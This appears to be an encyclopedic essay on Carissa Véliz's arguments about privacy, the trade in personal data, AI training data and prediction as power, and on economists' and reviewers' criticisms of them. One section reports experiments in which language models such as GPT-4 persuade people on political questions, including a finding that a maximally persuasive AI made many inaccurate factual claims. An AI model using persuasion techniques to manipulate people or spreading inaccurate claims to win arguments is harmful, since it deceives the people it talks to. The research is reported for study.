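# Criticisms of Carissa Véliz's views on privacy and AI, and her replies

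## What Véliz argues about privacy, data and AI

Carissa Véliz is a philosopher and associate professor at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Her first book, *Privacy Is Power* (2020), was written for general readers and argues against the trade in personal data. She then published "Moral zombies" (2021), a paper on whether algorithms can be moral agents, and *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), an academic study. Her latest book, *Prophecy*, appeared in the United States in April 2026 and in Britain in May. The institute's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction* describes it as an account of prediction from ancient oracles to modern algorithms.

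Véliz became interested in privacy while researching her family's history. In *Carissa Véliz*, an interview for the website Tech Policy Press, she told Hendrix (2021) that her relatives had fled the Spanish Civil War for Mexico, and that she found things about them in the archives that they had never mentioned. She wondered whether she had a right to know these things or to write about them. That summer, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of government surveillance. Véliz looked for philosophical work on privacy, found little, most of it out of date, and changed the subject of her dissertation.

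### Data as a source of power

Véliz uses "personal data" to mean information about an identifiable person, such as location, purchases, health or contacts. The data economy is the business of collecting, analysing and selling that information, mostly to target advertising. Véliz describes this business as the internet's main source of funding in *What Does Privacy Really Mean Under Surveillance Capitalism?*, an extract from the introduction to *Privacy Is Power*.

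Véliz thinks the power that personal data gives companies matters more than the money it is worth. In a 2019 essay, excerpted in the Open University's *Privacy is Power*, she wrote that Facebook and Google do not technically sell their users' data but "sell the power to influence you."

In *La privacidad como instrumento de resistencia colectiva*, a condensed version of the book's argument, Véliz (2021) distinguishes two ways of exercising this power. Soft power gets people to do or think something they otherwise would not. Her example is the supermarket loyalty card, which gives shoppers a discount in return for letting the company watch them and then nudge them towards certain products. Hard power overrides a person's will, as when Google recorded the location of Android phones whose owners had told it not to. Véliz draws on the philosopher Rainer Forst, who defines power as the capacity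 to motivate others, and on Max Weber, who defined it as the capacity to carry out one's will despite resistance. Unlike Forst, she counts brute force as power, because she thinks an army that holds down a population plainly has power over it.

Soft power can even shape what people want. Designers who understand the brain's dopamine system can build addictive apps, and a campaign that knows a voter's personality can tailor its advertisement to fit. Véliz adds Michel Foucault's point that whoever has power also decides what counts as knowledge. For example, Google assigns each user an age, a gender and a set of interests, and advertisers treat the user accordingly, whether or not Google is right.

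She borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison of power to energy, which can change from one form into another. Her main example is Google, which in 2000 had a popular search engine but no sustainable way of making money from it. It then began using what it learned from searches to sell advertisements, and its revenue grew by 3,590% within four years. Money on that scale pays for lobbying, so data turns into political influence. She told Hendrix that one job of good regulation is to block such conversions, so that a rich company does not automatically become politically powerful.

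Governments did little to stop technology companies from gaining power through personal data. The US Federal Trade Commission recommended in 2000 that Congress regulate online privacy, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the government wanted access to the same data and the plans lapsed. In a keynote transcribed by GRC World Forums (2021), Véliz argued that competition law also failed to detect this growing power, because the usual test for a monopoly is whether a firm can raise its prices without losing customers, and Facebook and Google charge their users nothing. She would instead test whether a company can impose exploitative terms of any kind without losing customers.

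Véliz's political conclusion is that a free society has to leave data with the people. If companies hold it, she writes, the wealthy will rule, and if governments hold too much of it, some form of authoritarianism will follow. *Prophecy* extends the argument to forecasting. In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, she calls surveillance and prediction "partners in crime in the struggle for power" and writes that there would be less interest in surveilling people if nobody were trying to predict their lives.

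The 2024 book gives these claims a more careful philosophical basis. In *New book*, her summary of it, Véliz distinguishes having privacy from having a right to it. A person has privacy to the extent that others have not accessed her personal information or space, while the right to privacy concerns her control over that access. Véliz also proposes a "Law of Digitization", which states that turning anything analogue into data makes it trackable, so more digitisation means more surveillance. She argues that people fail to object because the harm is hard to notice or measure, and that they come to believe surveillance has no significant moral cost, a mistake she calls the surveillance delusion.

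### Privacy as a collective matter

In the *New Statesman* in 2019, Véliz argued that people who say they have nothing to hide and people who worry about hackers both misunderstand privacy by seeing it in personal terms, because organisations rarely use data about one person at a time. Someone who sends a saliva sample to a DNA-testing company also gives it information about her siblings, distant cousins and future grandchildren. An insurer might one day use that information, or a government might use it to find refugees to deport. Someone who gives an app access to her phone contacts also shares the number of a friend who has kept it private for years.

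Her largest example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that built psychological profiles from Facebook data. By her account, only 270,000 users agreed to the collection, but the firm took the data of some 87 million people, nearly all of them friends of those users. It then tried to match its profiles to voters around the world who had no connection with any of these people.

Véliz argues that one person's consent cannot settle whether a use of data is acceptable. In the keynote that GRC World Forums transcribed, she imagines walking into a hospital and asking the doctors to infect her with coronavirus because it sounds like an interesting experience. Even if the doctors were willing, society could forbid it, since she might infect others. She makes the same argument about people who say they do not mind exposure. She also said on PBS's *The Inhumanity of Data Theft* (2022)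 that journalists cannot protect their sources without privacy, and that a democracy needs journalists.

### Why she calls personal data toxic

Véliz would object to stockpiling personal data even if no company or government set out to dominate anyone. She compares personal data to asbestos, which is cheap to mine, very useful and deadly. She argues that personal data is dangerous because it is sensitive, easy to misuse and hard to keep safe, and because many parties want it, from criminals to insurers and intelligence agencies. The longer an organisation keeps it, the more likely someone is to use it against the people it describes.

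Véliz cites many cases of harm involving personal data. In 2014 a data broker, a company that gathers and sells personal information, sold the details of several hundred thousand people to fraudsters, who stole from their bank accounts. In 2015 hackers released the customer database of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and exposed about thirty million users. Extortion, divorces and suicides followed. In 2018 the fitness company Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes, not seeing the danger, and revealed the locations of secret army bases. A ban on selling personal data would have stopped only the broker, which helps to explain why Véliz also wants other measures.

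Véliz argues that the harm extends beyond the people whose data leaks. In *We need to stop the data economy*, Véliz (2020) warns institutions that "every data point is a possible leak, a possible lawsuit". She also argues that societies suffer when companies stop treating citizens as equals and show them different prices and opportunities based on the data held about them.

Her most frequent example is from the Second World War. The Netherlands kept detailed population records that included religion, and the Nazis found and killed about three quarters of the country's Jews. In France, which had decided in 1872 not to collect such information, they killed about a quarter. René Carmille, a French army official with access to punch-card machines, offered to run a census that would fill the gap, but he stalled for months and never recorded the answers about religion. The Nazis discovered what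 he had done, and he died in a camp. The resistance in Amsterdam set fire to the registry but destroyed only about 15% of the records. Véliz attributes the Dutch losses to two mistakes, collecting more data than necessary and having no quick way to delete it. She thinks today's governments and companies are repeating both on a far larger scale.

### What she would ban and what she would allow

Véliz often sums up her programme as ending the data economy. The ban she proposes would stop the sale of personal data but not its collection or analysis, which the phrase, read literally, would also forbid. "Personal data is not the kind of thing that should be bought and sold," she said in a keynote transcribed by GRC World Forums, before adding, "Yes, you can collect it if you need it." She said the same about analysing it. In her 2020 article, she asks governments for "a complete ban on personal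 data trades" and adds personal data to the things that even very capitalist societies keep off the market, such as votes, organs and the results of sports matches.

Véliz told Hendrix that doctors need to know what is wrong with their patients, but that this is no reason to let anyone sell the records. The ban would not cover data that identifies nobody, such as measurements of air quality or melting glaciers. She concedes that the boundary between personal and anonymous data moves, because new tools can re-identify people in data that once looked anonymous.

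Some of Véliz's statements go further than a ban on selling data. She writes that no one should be able to profit from exploiting sensitive information, which on its face would also cover a company that makes money by analysing data without selling it. She also wants no collection to be the default, so that a website would gather no data until the visitor opted in. At present, visitors have to refuse cookies on site after site.

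Google and Facebook could survive a ban on selling personal data fairly well if they sell influence instead. Véliz has a separate proposal for them in *Why Targeted Ads Are a Disaster for Democracy*, an extract from the book's policy chapter. She wants to "ban personalized ads completely", meaning ads that a company chooses for someone using data about her identity or behaviour. Contextual ads would remain legal. A person who types "shoes" into a search engine could still see ads for shoes, since the advertiser does not need to know who she is. Véliz rejects a milder ban on political ads alone, which Twitter adopted in 2019, because nobody can say clearly which ads are political. An ad that denies climate change might be, and so might one for a family-planning clinic.

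Véliz objects in part to real-time bidding, in which advertisers compete to show a person one of these ads while the page is still loading. The auction may send them details such as the person's sexual orientation or politics before that person has agreed to anything. Véliz argues that businesses get little in return, citing preliminary research in which ads that used cookies raised revenue by only about four percent. But an effect of that size on voters could decide an election.

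Accounts differ on the scope of this second ban. The extract and the keynote refer to ads, whereas the University of Oxford's *A ticking time bomb*, an article about the book, lists a ban on "personalised content", which would presumably also cover news feeds and recommendations. The article's reason is that personalisation splits the public sphere into individual ones. IAPP (2021), in a review for privacy professionals, explains the worry that people who see only their own side's political advertising lose the shared reality they need to talk to one another. By early 2022, Véliz was supporting a US bill against surveillance advertising, as she told PBS.

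Under Véliz's proposals, organisations that still held personal data would owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in another person's interest. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers already owe one, because their clients depend on them and their interests can conflict with their clients'. A surgeon might want to operate for the fee or the practice, but may do so only if the operation is good for the patient. Véliz wants anyone who holds personal data to use it "in our interest only". The duty would cover how data is used, so it would apply even to a company that had collected its data lawfully and never sold any.

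She also wants much higher standards of cybersecurity, and says that an organisation that cannot keep sensitive data safe should not collect it. Hendrix mentions other proposals in the book, including a ban on surveillance equipment, funding for privacy regulators, antitrust action and more protection for children. Véliz cites the ozone layer in reply to readers who find these proposals unrealistic. Scientists reported its depletion over the Antarctic in 1985, two years later governments signed a treaty against the chemicals responsible, and industry found substitutes.

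### Moral agents and prophets

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that only sentient beings, those that can feel pleasure and pain, can be moral agents. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Algorithms feel nothing, she says, so the people who design, commission and supervise them remain responsible for the harm the algorithms cause.

In McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026), a podcast interview about her latest book, Véliz calls many predictions "veiled commands" because they sound like descriptions of the future but function as instructions for how to behave. She argues that technology executives who announce how everyone will soon be using AI often have a financial interest in that future, and that their announcements help bring it about.

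These views have led to disputes over whether a ban on the trade in personal data would harm innovation and AI research, whether data and predictions give companies as much power as Véliz says, and whether a moral agent must be able to feel.

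## Would banning the trade in personal data harm innovation and AI research?

A ban on selling personal data would stop useful sales along with harmful ones, and economists have a general reason to think the loss could be large. Data is nonrival, which means many firms can use the same record without using it up. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that society can therefore gain when many firms use the same medical records or driving data, even after allowing for people's wish for privacy. But firms tend to hoard data because they fear a rival will use it to displace them.

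Jones and Tonetti propose nearly the opposite of Véliz's remedy. They would let consumers own and sell their data, so that each person weighs privacy against payment. As VoxEU explains, they also model a government that outlaws data sales between firms to protect privacy. This policy is very close to Véliz's ban and leaves each firm with only the data it gathered itself.

Their model treats privacy as a preference that money can offset. Véliz would object that people who sell their own data also expose others. Khera (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from within economics, arguing that a market in personal data makes the right to privacy tradeable. Khera thinks this market has all the features of what the philosopher Debra Satz calls "noxious markets", and that society should treat it like child labour or the trade in organs. If that is right, the economic gains alone cannot decide whether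 to ban the trade, but anyone who supports the ban still needs some idea of what would be lost.

### Gilbert's case for sharing

Sam Gilbert makes the optimistic case in *Good Data* (2021). He was an affiliated researcher at Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy and had worked in data-driven marketing and at the data company Experian. He says in the institute's *New book on an optimist's guide to our digital future* (2021) that treating data as "a common resource" was already helping the response to the pandemic. One of the book's examples is Google Trends, whose search data suggested that some lockdowns were good for people's well-being.

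He also defends targeted advertising. In the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Even annoying ads can be good for us* (2021), he argues that targeting "makes it easier for startups and local businesses to compete with large incumbents". A small shop cannot afford to advertise to everyone but may be able to pay to reach the few people likely to buy.

Gilbert says he opposes "surveillance capitalism theory", best known from Shoshana Zuboff's work, and he does not name Véliz in these statements. The blogger Terence Eden compares the book with *Privacy Is Power* and much prefers Véliz's. Véliz does not appear to have answered Gilbert by name.

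Gilbert's and Véliz's proposals conflict less than their outlooks do. According to Eden, in *Book Review*, Gilbert compares giving data to technology companies with donating organs, and ends by asking those companies to open their data to help solve big problems. Véliz's comparison with organs allows for this, since most countries let people donate organs but not sell them. Her ban on trade would not stop a company from publishing data for free, although her view that personal data is toxic is a reason not to. Google Trends publishes search totals and could continue in any case.

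Gilbert's point about small businesses is an objection to Véliz's proposed ban on personalised ads rather than to her ban on trading data, because a shop that buys a Facebook ad never receives the data. Other estimates of the value of such ads are higher than the four percent Véliz cites. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review published in February 2026, Martin and von Grafenstein describe several studies in which site visits, advertising revenue and online sales fell by roughly 5 to 15% after Europe tightened its privacy rules, probably because marketing became less effective. They add that the true fall may be smaller, because visitors who refuse tracking are no longer counted.

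### What happened under the GDPR

Most of the evidence on privacy law and innovation comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Researchers usually compare European firms with similar firms elsewhere, before and after that date, and attribute any new gap between them to the law.

The most dramatic result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. But researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) found no similar drop in Apple's App Store, and point out that Google was removing and hiding poor-quality apps at the time. Martin and von Grafenstein share these doubts and note that Europe accounts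 for less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue, which makes a European law an unlikely reason for so many developers to give up.

The evidence on investment is harder to dismiss. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, studied venture deals from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in American ventures, and the sums invested fell by 13.2%. Declines among European investors were smaller and not statistically significant. The NBER's digest of the study, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and adds that the pullback eased over time.

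In the current version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compare industries that depend heavily on data with industries that do not, to help rule out other changes that affected all European start-ups. They find a 19.2% relative fall in financing rounds that involved American investors and no European ones. ITIF (2025), an American think tank, cites a larger fall of 26% in venture investment in European technology firms relative to the United States. It argues that big companies can afford to comply with the GDPR but small start-ups cannot.

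*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) examines how much data firms use, based on seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider covering tens of thousands of firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. The researchers estimate that the law raised the cost of data by 22% on average, and by less for larger firms. Yet total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what firms spend. The researchers did not measure lost innovation or the benefits of privacy.

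Martin and von Grafenstein reject the method behind the 22% figure, which infers the cost of data from the balance between storage and computing. The GDPR regulates computing on personal data as much as storing it, so a shift between the two is weak evidence of that cost. They also suspect that the American AI boom, which accelerated from 2018, explains much of the gap.

Even so, they conclude that the GDPR has significantly harmed innovation in Europe, though they had expected to find little effect. In every annual survey since 2020 by the German industry association Bitkom, at least 56% of responding companies have said the law made them abandon innovation projects or never start them. The measured effects are much smaller. Up to 2020, German firms' total innovation output had not fallen, though sales of products new to the market had dropped by 0.9%. Medical research may have suffered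 more than online advertising, which Martin and von Grafenstein call a perverse outcome. One Nordic research group reported spending more time on compliance than on research. But in Finland, research using medical registries declined after a national law, not after the GDPR.

### Why this is weak evidence about a ban on sales

These studies measure the effects of the GDPR, which regulates everything done with personal data, from collecting it to erasing it. Véliz's ban would cover only selling it. A manufacturer that neither buys nor sells personal data still has to pay to comply with the GDPR, but the ban would cost it almost nothing. The GDPR also doesn't prohibit any particular use of data outright, and much of the data economy continued under it. Tracking on European websites fell sharply in May 2018 but largely recovered within 6 to 18 months. The European figures may therefore exaggerate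 what the ban would cost such a manufacturer and understate what it would cost a company that depends on buying data.

California offers a closer comparison. Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet (2021), in *Privacy Laws and Value of Personal Data*, studied 11,436 conversational AI firms after the state limited the buying and selling of consumer data. Firms that already held their own data saw their products' ratings rise and collected more data than their competitors. In the model from a later version of the paper, *Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data*, firms suffer most if they rely heavily on data but have few customers to collect it from.

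This is the best evidence that Véliz's ban could entrench large companies. California only limited the trade, whereas a complete ban would leave Google with its own search records and a start-up with no legal way to buy comparable ones. Silicon Continent reports that Google and Facebook also gained market share after the GDPR, although the effect lessened over time. Véliz also wants antitrust action and an end to the personalised ads that make Google's data so profitable. These might offset the advantage to large companies, but nobody has tested all her proposals together. On its own, the ban would probably help the companies she most wants to weaken.

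### Three cases

Suppose a hospital gives chest scans to a team training a model to detect tumours. If the team is at a university and gets the scans for free, the ban does not apply because there is no sale. If a company pays for them, the ban applies unless the hospital has anonymised the scans so well that nobody could trace them to patients. Véliz's wording leaves it unclear whether the ban would also cover a hospital that exchanged its scans for free use of the finished model or for shares in the company.

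Read strictly, Véliz's proposed fiduciary duty could forbid research that the ban on trade allows, because a patient who donates a scan to help train a model may never need that model herself. Véliz is also wary of researchers, writing in *Medical Privacy and Big Data* that "at best" health data might reach researchers on whose goodwill patients depend.

The ban would clearly stop a broker from selling the location records of identifiable phone owners. The broker could still sell anonymous counts of how many people cross a bridge each hour, which would be enough for some city planners. It could also keep the records and charge advertisers to reach everyone who had visited a certain clinic. Véliz and Law (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Harvesting*, call this selling "access to you", and only Véliz's separate ban on personalised ads would stop it. The ban on trade should apply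 if the broker sold insurers a risk score for each person, because a score about an identifiable person is personal data.

AI labs usually copy the public web text they use to train language models without buying it, so the ban would not stop them. Yet Stanford's institute for human-centred AI says that such large training sets inevitably include personal data unless developers take steps to prevent it. It adds that some training data comes from brokers or from licences, such as Google's deal to use content from the forum site Reddit. The ban would cover such deals wherever the posts were about identifiable people. Labs could then copy the posts for free but could not pay for them, which is surely not what Véliz wants. It is also unclear whether a lab sells personal data when it charges for a model that can repeat some of it. Véliz also wants personal data not to be collected by default,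 which would rule out far more of this training than the ban on trade.

### Does better medicine need more data?

Véliz doubts that more data always brings more knowledge. She told Hendrix that big data is good at predicting what people will buy because billions of people shop every day, whereas terrorism is so rare that collecting everyone's records only adds hay to the haystack. Simple arithmetic supports her, because if 100 people in a population of 100 million were terrorists, a system that classified 99% of people correctly would flag 99 of the terrorists and about a million innocent people. But tumours are much more common than terrorists, and a model can learn from thousands of confirmed cases, so by her own reasoning big data should work better for reading medical scans than for finding terrorists.

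She also cites two reviews of AI tools for Covid-19. Developers built hundreds of these tools, of which perhaps one or two were fit for clinical use. This is a good reason to test such tools before using them on patients, but it does not show that data was unhelpful, since a tool can also fail because its developers had too few scans or bad ones.

In her 2020 article, Véliz recommends that researchers protect patients with encryption and differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was included. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that such protection can make data less informative or harder to analyse. At a major German research hospital, rules on minimising data greatly reduced the value of the records for reuse. Véliz's simpler point, that doctors can use medical data without anyone selling it, is stronger.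 It applies well to hospitals and universities that are willing to share data, but less well to a start-up that has only money to offer.

### Training data for AI

In 2021 Véliz suggested to Hendrix that really intelligent AI would need much less data, because a child can learn from a few examples what a machine learns from millions. Language models have since become far more capable, but mostly by training on more text. They can now learn a new task from a few examples, though only after that training. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025) that even everything ever written in English is not enough.

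Privacy law does not seem to have pushed developers far towards the kind of AI Véliz hopes for. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of patents up to 2021 in which European companies filed 1.6% more patents for methods that need less data and 1.5% fewer for methods that need a lot of it. Their AI patents fell by 1.1% overall.

Since 2023 Véliz has asked for much more than a ban on selling personal data. In a 2025 interview with Raconteur, a business publication, she said that people cannot opt out of AI training. Companies do not know whose data they have used, and they would have to delete the model and retrain it to remove anyone's data. She argued that these systems break British and European privacy law, and worried that governments would change the law to suit the technology. When the interviewer suggested that the GDPR was too slow and inadequate, she blamed the law's faults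 on company lobbying and said that regulation was "not going far enough".

In Privacy Guides' *Interview with Carissa Véliz* (2026), she described her ideal as AI that is trained on no personal data and takes none from its users. She expects that a technology based more on reasoning would need less data and energy and make up fewer facts, and she admits that this is "a tall order". It may be harder than she suggests, because personal data, as she uses the term, includes news reports and biographies, and a model trained without them would lack basic facts such as who governs France. Véliz could exempt public figures, but she does not discuss this in either interview, or explain how a lab would find everyone else's data in billions of pages.

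### Competing on privacy, and competing with China

Véliz also argues that privacy can be good for business. In the *Harvard Business Review*, she accepted that control of personal data had long given companies a competitive advantage, but wrote that consumers were increasingly worried about giving it up. She told Hendrix that if 5 to 10% of people tried to protect their privacy, companies would see that privacy sells. Her favourite example is the messaging app Signal, which made encryption easy and which other companies then copied. She also praises the encrypted email company Proton, and discloses that she sits unpaid on its foundation's board.

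Signal helped change its industry, but it is a non-profit that relies on donations, so its success is weak evidence of what investors will fund. The evidence on trust is mixed. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Impact of GDPR on data privacy and global digital trade* suggests that the GDPR made users less hesitant about foreign apps but raised costs for smaller firms. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical study of whether the GDPR increased trust, and it found no increase. They add that people routinely use products from companies they say they distrust. The GDPR created a new industry in compliance software, but American firms dominate it. Véliz does not rely on the market alone, and told Hendrix that there is "no way around" regulation.

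Technology companies have long argued that regulating the trade in personal data would help China, whose companies would keep collecting data and build better AI. Véliz replied in September 2021 that China had just passed one of the strictest privacy laws in the world, even though its technology companies' shares had fallen. She suggested that its government had recognised stored personal data as a danger to national security, because rivals would eventually get hold of it. This is a good answer to the claim that China would never regulate its companies. But a strict privacy law is not a ban on selling data, and she said in the same interview that China probably surveils its people more than any other country.

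Véliz's case would be stronger if she could show that rules on data need not slow AI down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's view that it is too simple to blame the GDPR for Europe's innovation gap. It also cites IBM, which reported that standards for recording where data comes from cut the time needed to clear outside data for use in AI by 58%. But those standards make it easier to use other companies' data, and Véliz would ban IBM from buying personal data from those companies.

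## Does she overstate the power that data and predictions give companies?

Véliz thinks Google and Facebook sell influence over their users. If personal data does little to help companies change people's minds, she overstates the power of these companies. Language models have made it easier to test whether personal data helps, because they can write a different message for each person at almost no cost. Two large experiments from 2025 seemed to have opposite results.

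### How much personal data adds to persuasion

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated online for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In half of the debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, to show whether they had moved towards their opponent's side.

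When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, and human opponents who had the details lowered them by 15.7%, but neither of these results was statistically significant.

The 81.2% figure comes from comparing an AI that had personal data with people who did not, so it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of arguing against an AI. Testing Véliz's claim requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The researchers originally reported a significant difference between the two, but withdrew that finding in an *Author Correction* of September 2026 after discovering a calculation error. They estimate that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.9% to a rise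 of 127.6%, so the data may have made a large difference or none. Some researchers still cite the wrong comparison. For example, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives 81.2% as the advantage over "a persuader operating without personalization data" and calls this a consensus.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran a much larger test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They measured opinions on a 100-point scale. Without personalisation, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points on average. Personalisation added 0.43 points, and none of the three methods added more than one point. The simplest method was to tell the model what the person thought about the issue and why. The other two used this information, along with nine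 personal facts such as age and party, to train the model or to train a second model that picked the first one's most persuasive replies.

Other techniques worked much better. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and extra training could increase persuasiveness by up to 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI using every technique would move opinions by 15.9 points, though about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

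Since the correction, the two experiments hardly conflict, because both are compatible with a small benefit from personal data. Later results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals written for a different sort of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones in both. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still describes the evidence as divided.

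These findings suggest that AI could give companies a lot of power over opinion, but little of it would come from knowing who they are talking to. A ban on personalised ads would leave most of that power in place. Véliz could reply that small effects matter when a company reaches millions of people, and Hackenburg and colleagues agree that they can matter. But nobody can convert 0.43 points on an opinion scale into votes, so an effect of that size does not establish that personal data swings elections.

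The experiments also test only part of what she means by soft power, which is whether an argument works better when it is written for a particular person. Advertisers also use data to decide whom to approach and when, as the small shop does in Sam Gilbert's defence of targeted ads. Google has years of records about its users, while GPT-4 had six answers from a survey. A platform might be able to do more with its records than the researchers could with those answers, but Véliz would need evidence that it does.

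The Cambridge Analytica scandal did not show that the firm's advertisements changed many votes. The 87 million people in Véliz's account are those whose data the firm took, whether or not it persuaded them. Hackenburg and colleagues link much of the concern about personalised persuasion to widely publicised claims about the firm's role in the 2016 EU referendum and US presidential election.

### Harms that need no persuasion

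Much of what Véliz fears can happen without anyone changing their mind. Ashley Madison's customers suffered because other people learned facts about them. The Dutch population records helped the Nazis find Jews, and would have done so even if Nazi propaganda had persuaded no one.

Jenneke Evers (2021) describes a more recent case in a review of *Privacy Is Power* for the journal *Prometheus*. US immigration investigators used a private database of hundreds of millions of utility records to track people down, raid their homes and deport them. Evers points out that these people had to choose between basic needs and the risk of deportation. Véliz's ban would stop a company from selling such records but not a government from demanding them or collecting its own, which is why Véliz also wants organisations to collect less.

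Discrimination works in a similar way. In Véliz and Green's *Prophecy* (2026), an Oxford podcast named after the book, Véliz imagines a job applicant whom an algorithm rates as unemployable. If other employers use the same algorithm, or one trained on the same data, they will probably reject him too. His failure to find work then looks like proof that the algorithm was right. She also mentions a hiring algorithm that Amazon tried. Most of the company's successful applicants over the previous ten years had been men, and the algorithm marked down CVs that mentioned, for example, a women's football team.

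The hiring algorithm is Véliz's best example of a prediction that gives a company power. The employer acts on the prediction whether or not the applicant believes it or even knows about it. Nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, so the algorithm's apparent accuracy is little evidence that it predicts well. The amount of harm depends on how many employers rely on similar tools, and Véliz gives no figure.

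Personalised prices do not depend on persuasion either. A shop that can estimate the most a customer would pay for milk can charge her that much without making her want it more. A shop might offer poorer customers a discount, but they would have no way of knowing whether they were getting one. Maryland passed a law on personalised pricing by food retailers in 2026.

Most of Véliz's case for banning the trade in personal data would hold even if targeting persuaded hardly anyone. Her argument that data turns into money and then into political influence would also hold, because Google can pay for lobbying with its advertising revenue as long as advertisers believe that targeting works. Her argument for banning personalised ads to protect elections would be weakened most, but she would still have other reasons for that ban, such as the sensitive details that advertising auctions send to bidders.

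### What Evers thinks she leaves out

Evers admires the book and calls it an ethics page-turner, but her criticisms suggest that Véliz understates the power of data in some respects. One criticism is that Véliz treats privacy as belonging only to individuals and to society as a whole. Evers thinks it also governs what people disclose to one another in their relationships. A woman may tell her doctor, but not her colleagues, that she is pregnant. If she tells Ovia, a pregnancy-tracking app, her employer may find out.

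On this view, what matters is whether information has moved into a relationship where different rules apply, which can happen without a sale. A clinic that told an employer about an employee's pregnancy for free would do the same harm as one that charged. Véliz's proposed ban on trade in personal data would not cover the free disclosure, although her proposed fiduciary duty should. Her 2024 book comes closer to Evers's view because it ties the right to privacy to people's control over access to their information.

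Evers also points out that Véliz borrows her account of power from Rainer Forst but leaves out domination and oppression, which are central to his account of injustice. Including domination would strengthen Véliz's argument. If an employer, a landlord and an insurer can all look up a woman's medical history, she has reason to be careful around them even if they never do. Their power over her doesn't depend on persuading her, so no experiment on advertising could show that it is small.

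Evers's third criticism is harder to accommodate. Véliz compares privacy to the blindfold on the figure of justice, because it helps people receive equal treatment. Evers replies that this works only if everyone has privacy, and poor people often do not. Homeless people in Los Angeles who apply for social housing must use a digital system that collects data about them. Poor women in the United States who apply for state-funded pregnancy aid must reveal the most intimate details of their lives.

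A ban on selling data would not help these people, because the state collects the data itself. An opt-in rule would not help them much either, since someone who needs a home will agree to almost anything. Evers accepts that Véliz acknowledges how technology perpetuates sexism and racism, but wants a more fundamental theory of it. Evers also doubts that Véliz's policies can work without a wider overhaul of the economy. Véliz does not appear to have replied to her.

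### Predictions as a form of power

In *Prophecy*, Véliz turns from what companies know about people to what they say about the future. The main lesson she wants readers to remember is that "predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". Most reviewers liked the book. BookBrowse's *Summary and Reviews of Prophecy by Carissa Véliz* quotes praise from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*. Ethics Unwrapped found it less tight than *Privacy Is Power* and said most of its criticisms of AI were familiar but well argued.

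Martin Cohen is much more critical in *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026). He first disputes Véliz's claim that there are no facts about the future, objecting that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow and that the sun will rise in the east. The sunrise is the better example, since Véliz could reply that arithmetic is not about future events.

But this dispute matters less than either of them suggests. In an October 2026 interview, The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, Véliz discussed a weather app whose forecasts of a 60% chance of rain come true 60% of the time. She said that even this app offers only an educated guess, though perhaps a very good and useful one. If so, the fact that a forecast is a guess is no reason to ignore it, and its value depends on how good the guess is.

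Cohen also thinks Véliz's attack is too sweeping, because it covers scientific and optimistic predictions as well as self-serving ones. In his view, the only alternative she offers is "an introverted opting out of the world". Véliz writes that prophets lose their influence over people who are not interested in worldly power. Cohen asks whether people who try to stop tyrants from bombing civilians are wrong to be interested in such power. Véliz does not seem to have answered him, but her later writing is less open to this objection because it urges readers to decide what future they want and work for it.

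### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

In September 2026 Véliz received dozens of press requests to comment on alarming statements about AI by prominent people in technology. She replied on 15 September in a post called *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026). Her example is the forecast that AI has more than a 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030. She tells readers to ask who is making such a forecast, whether that person's social circle might have distorted their judgement, and whether they stand to gain money or fame. She also tells readers to ask what evidence supports the number, or whether someone made it up.

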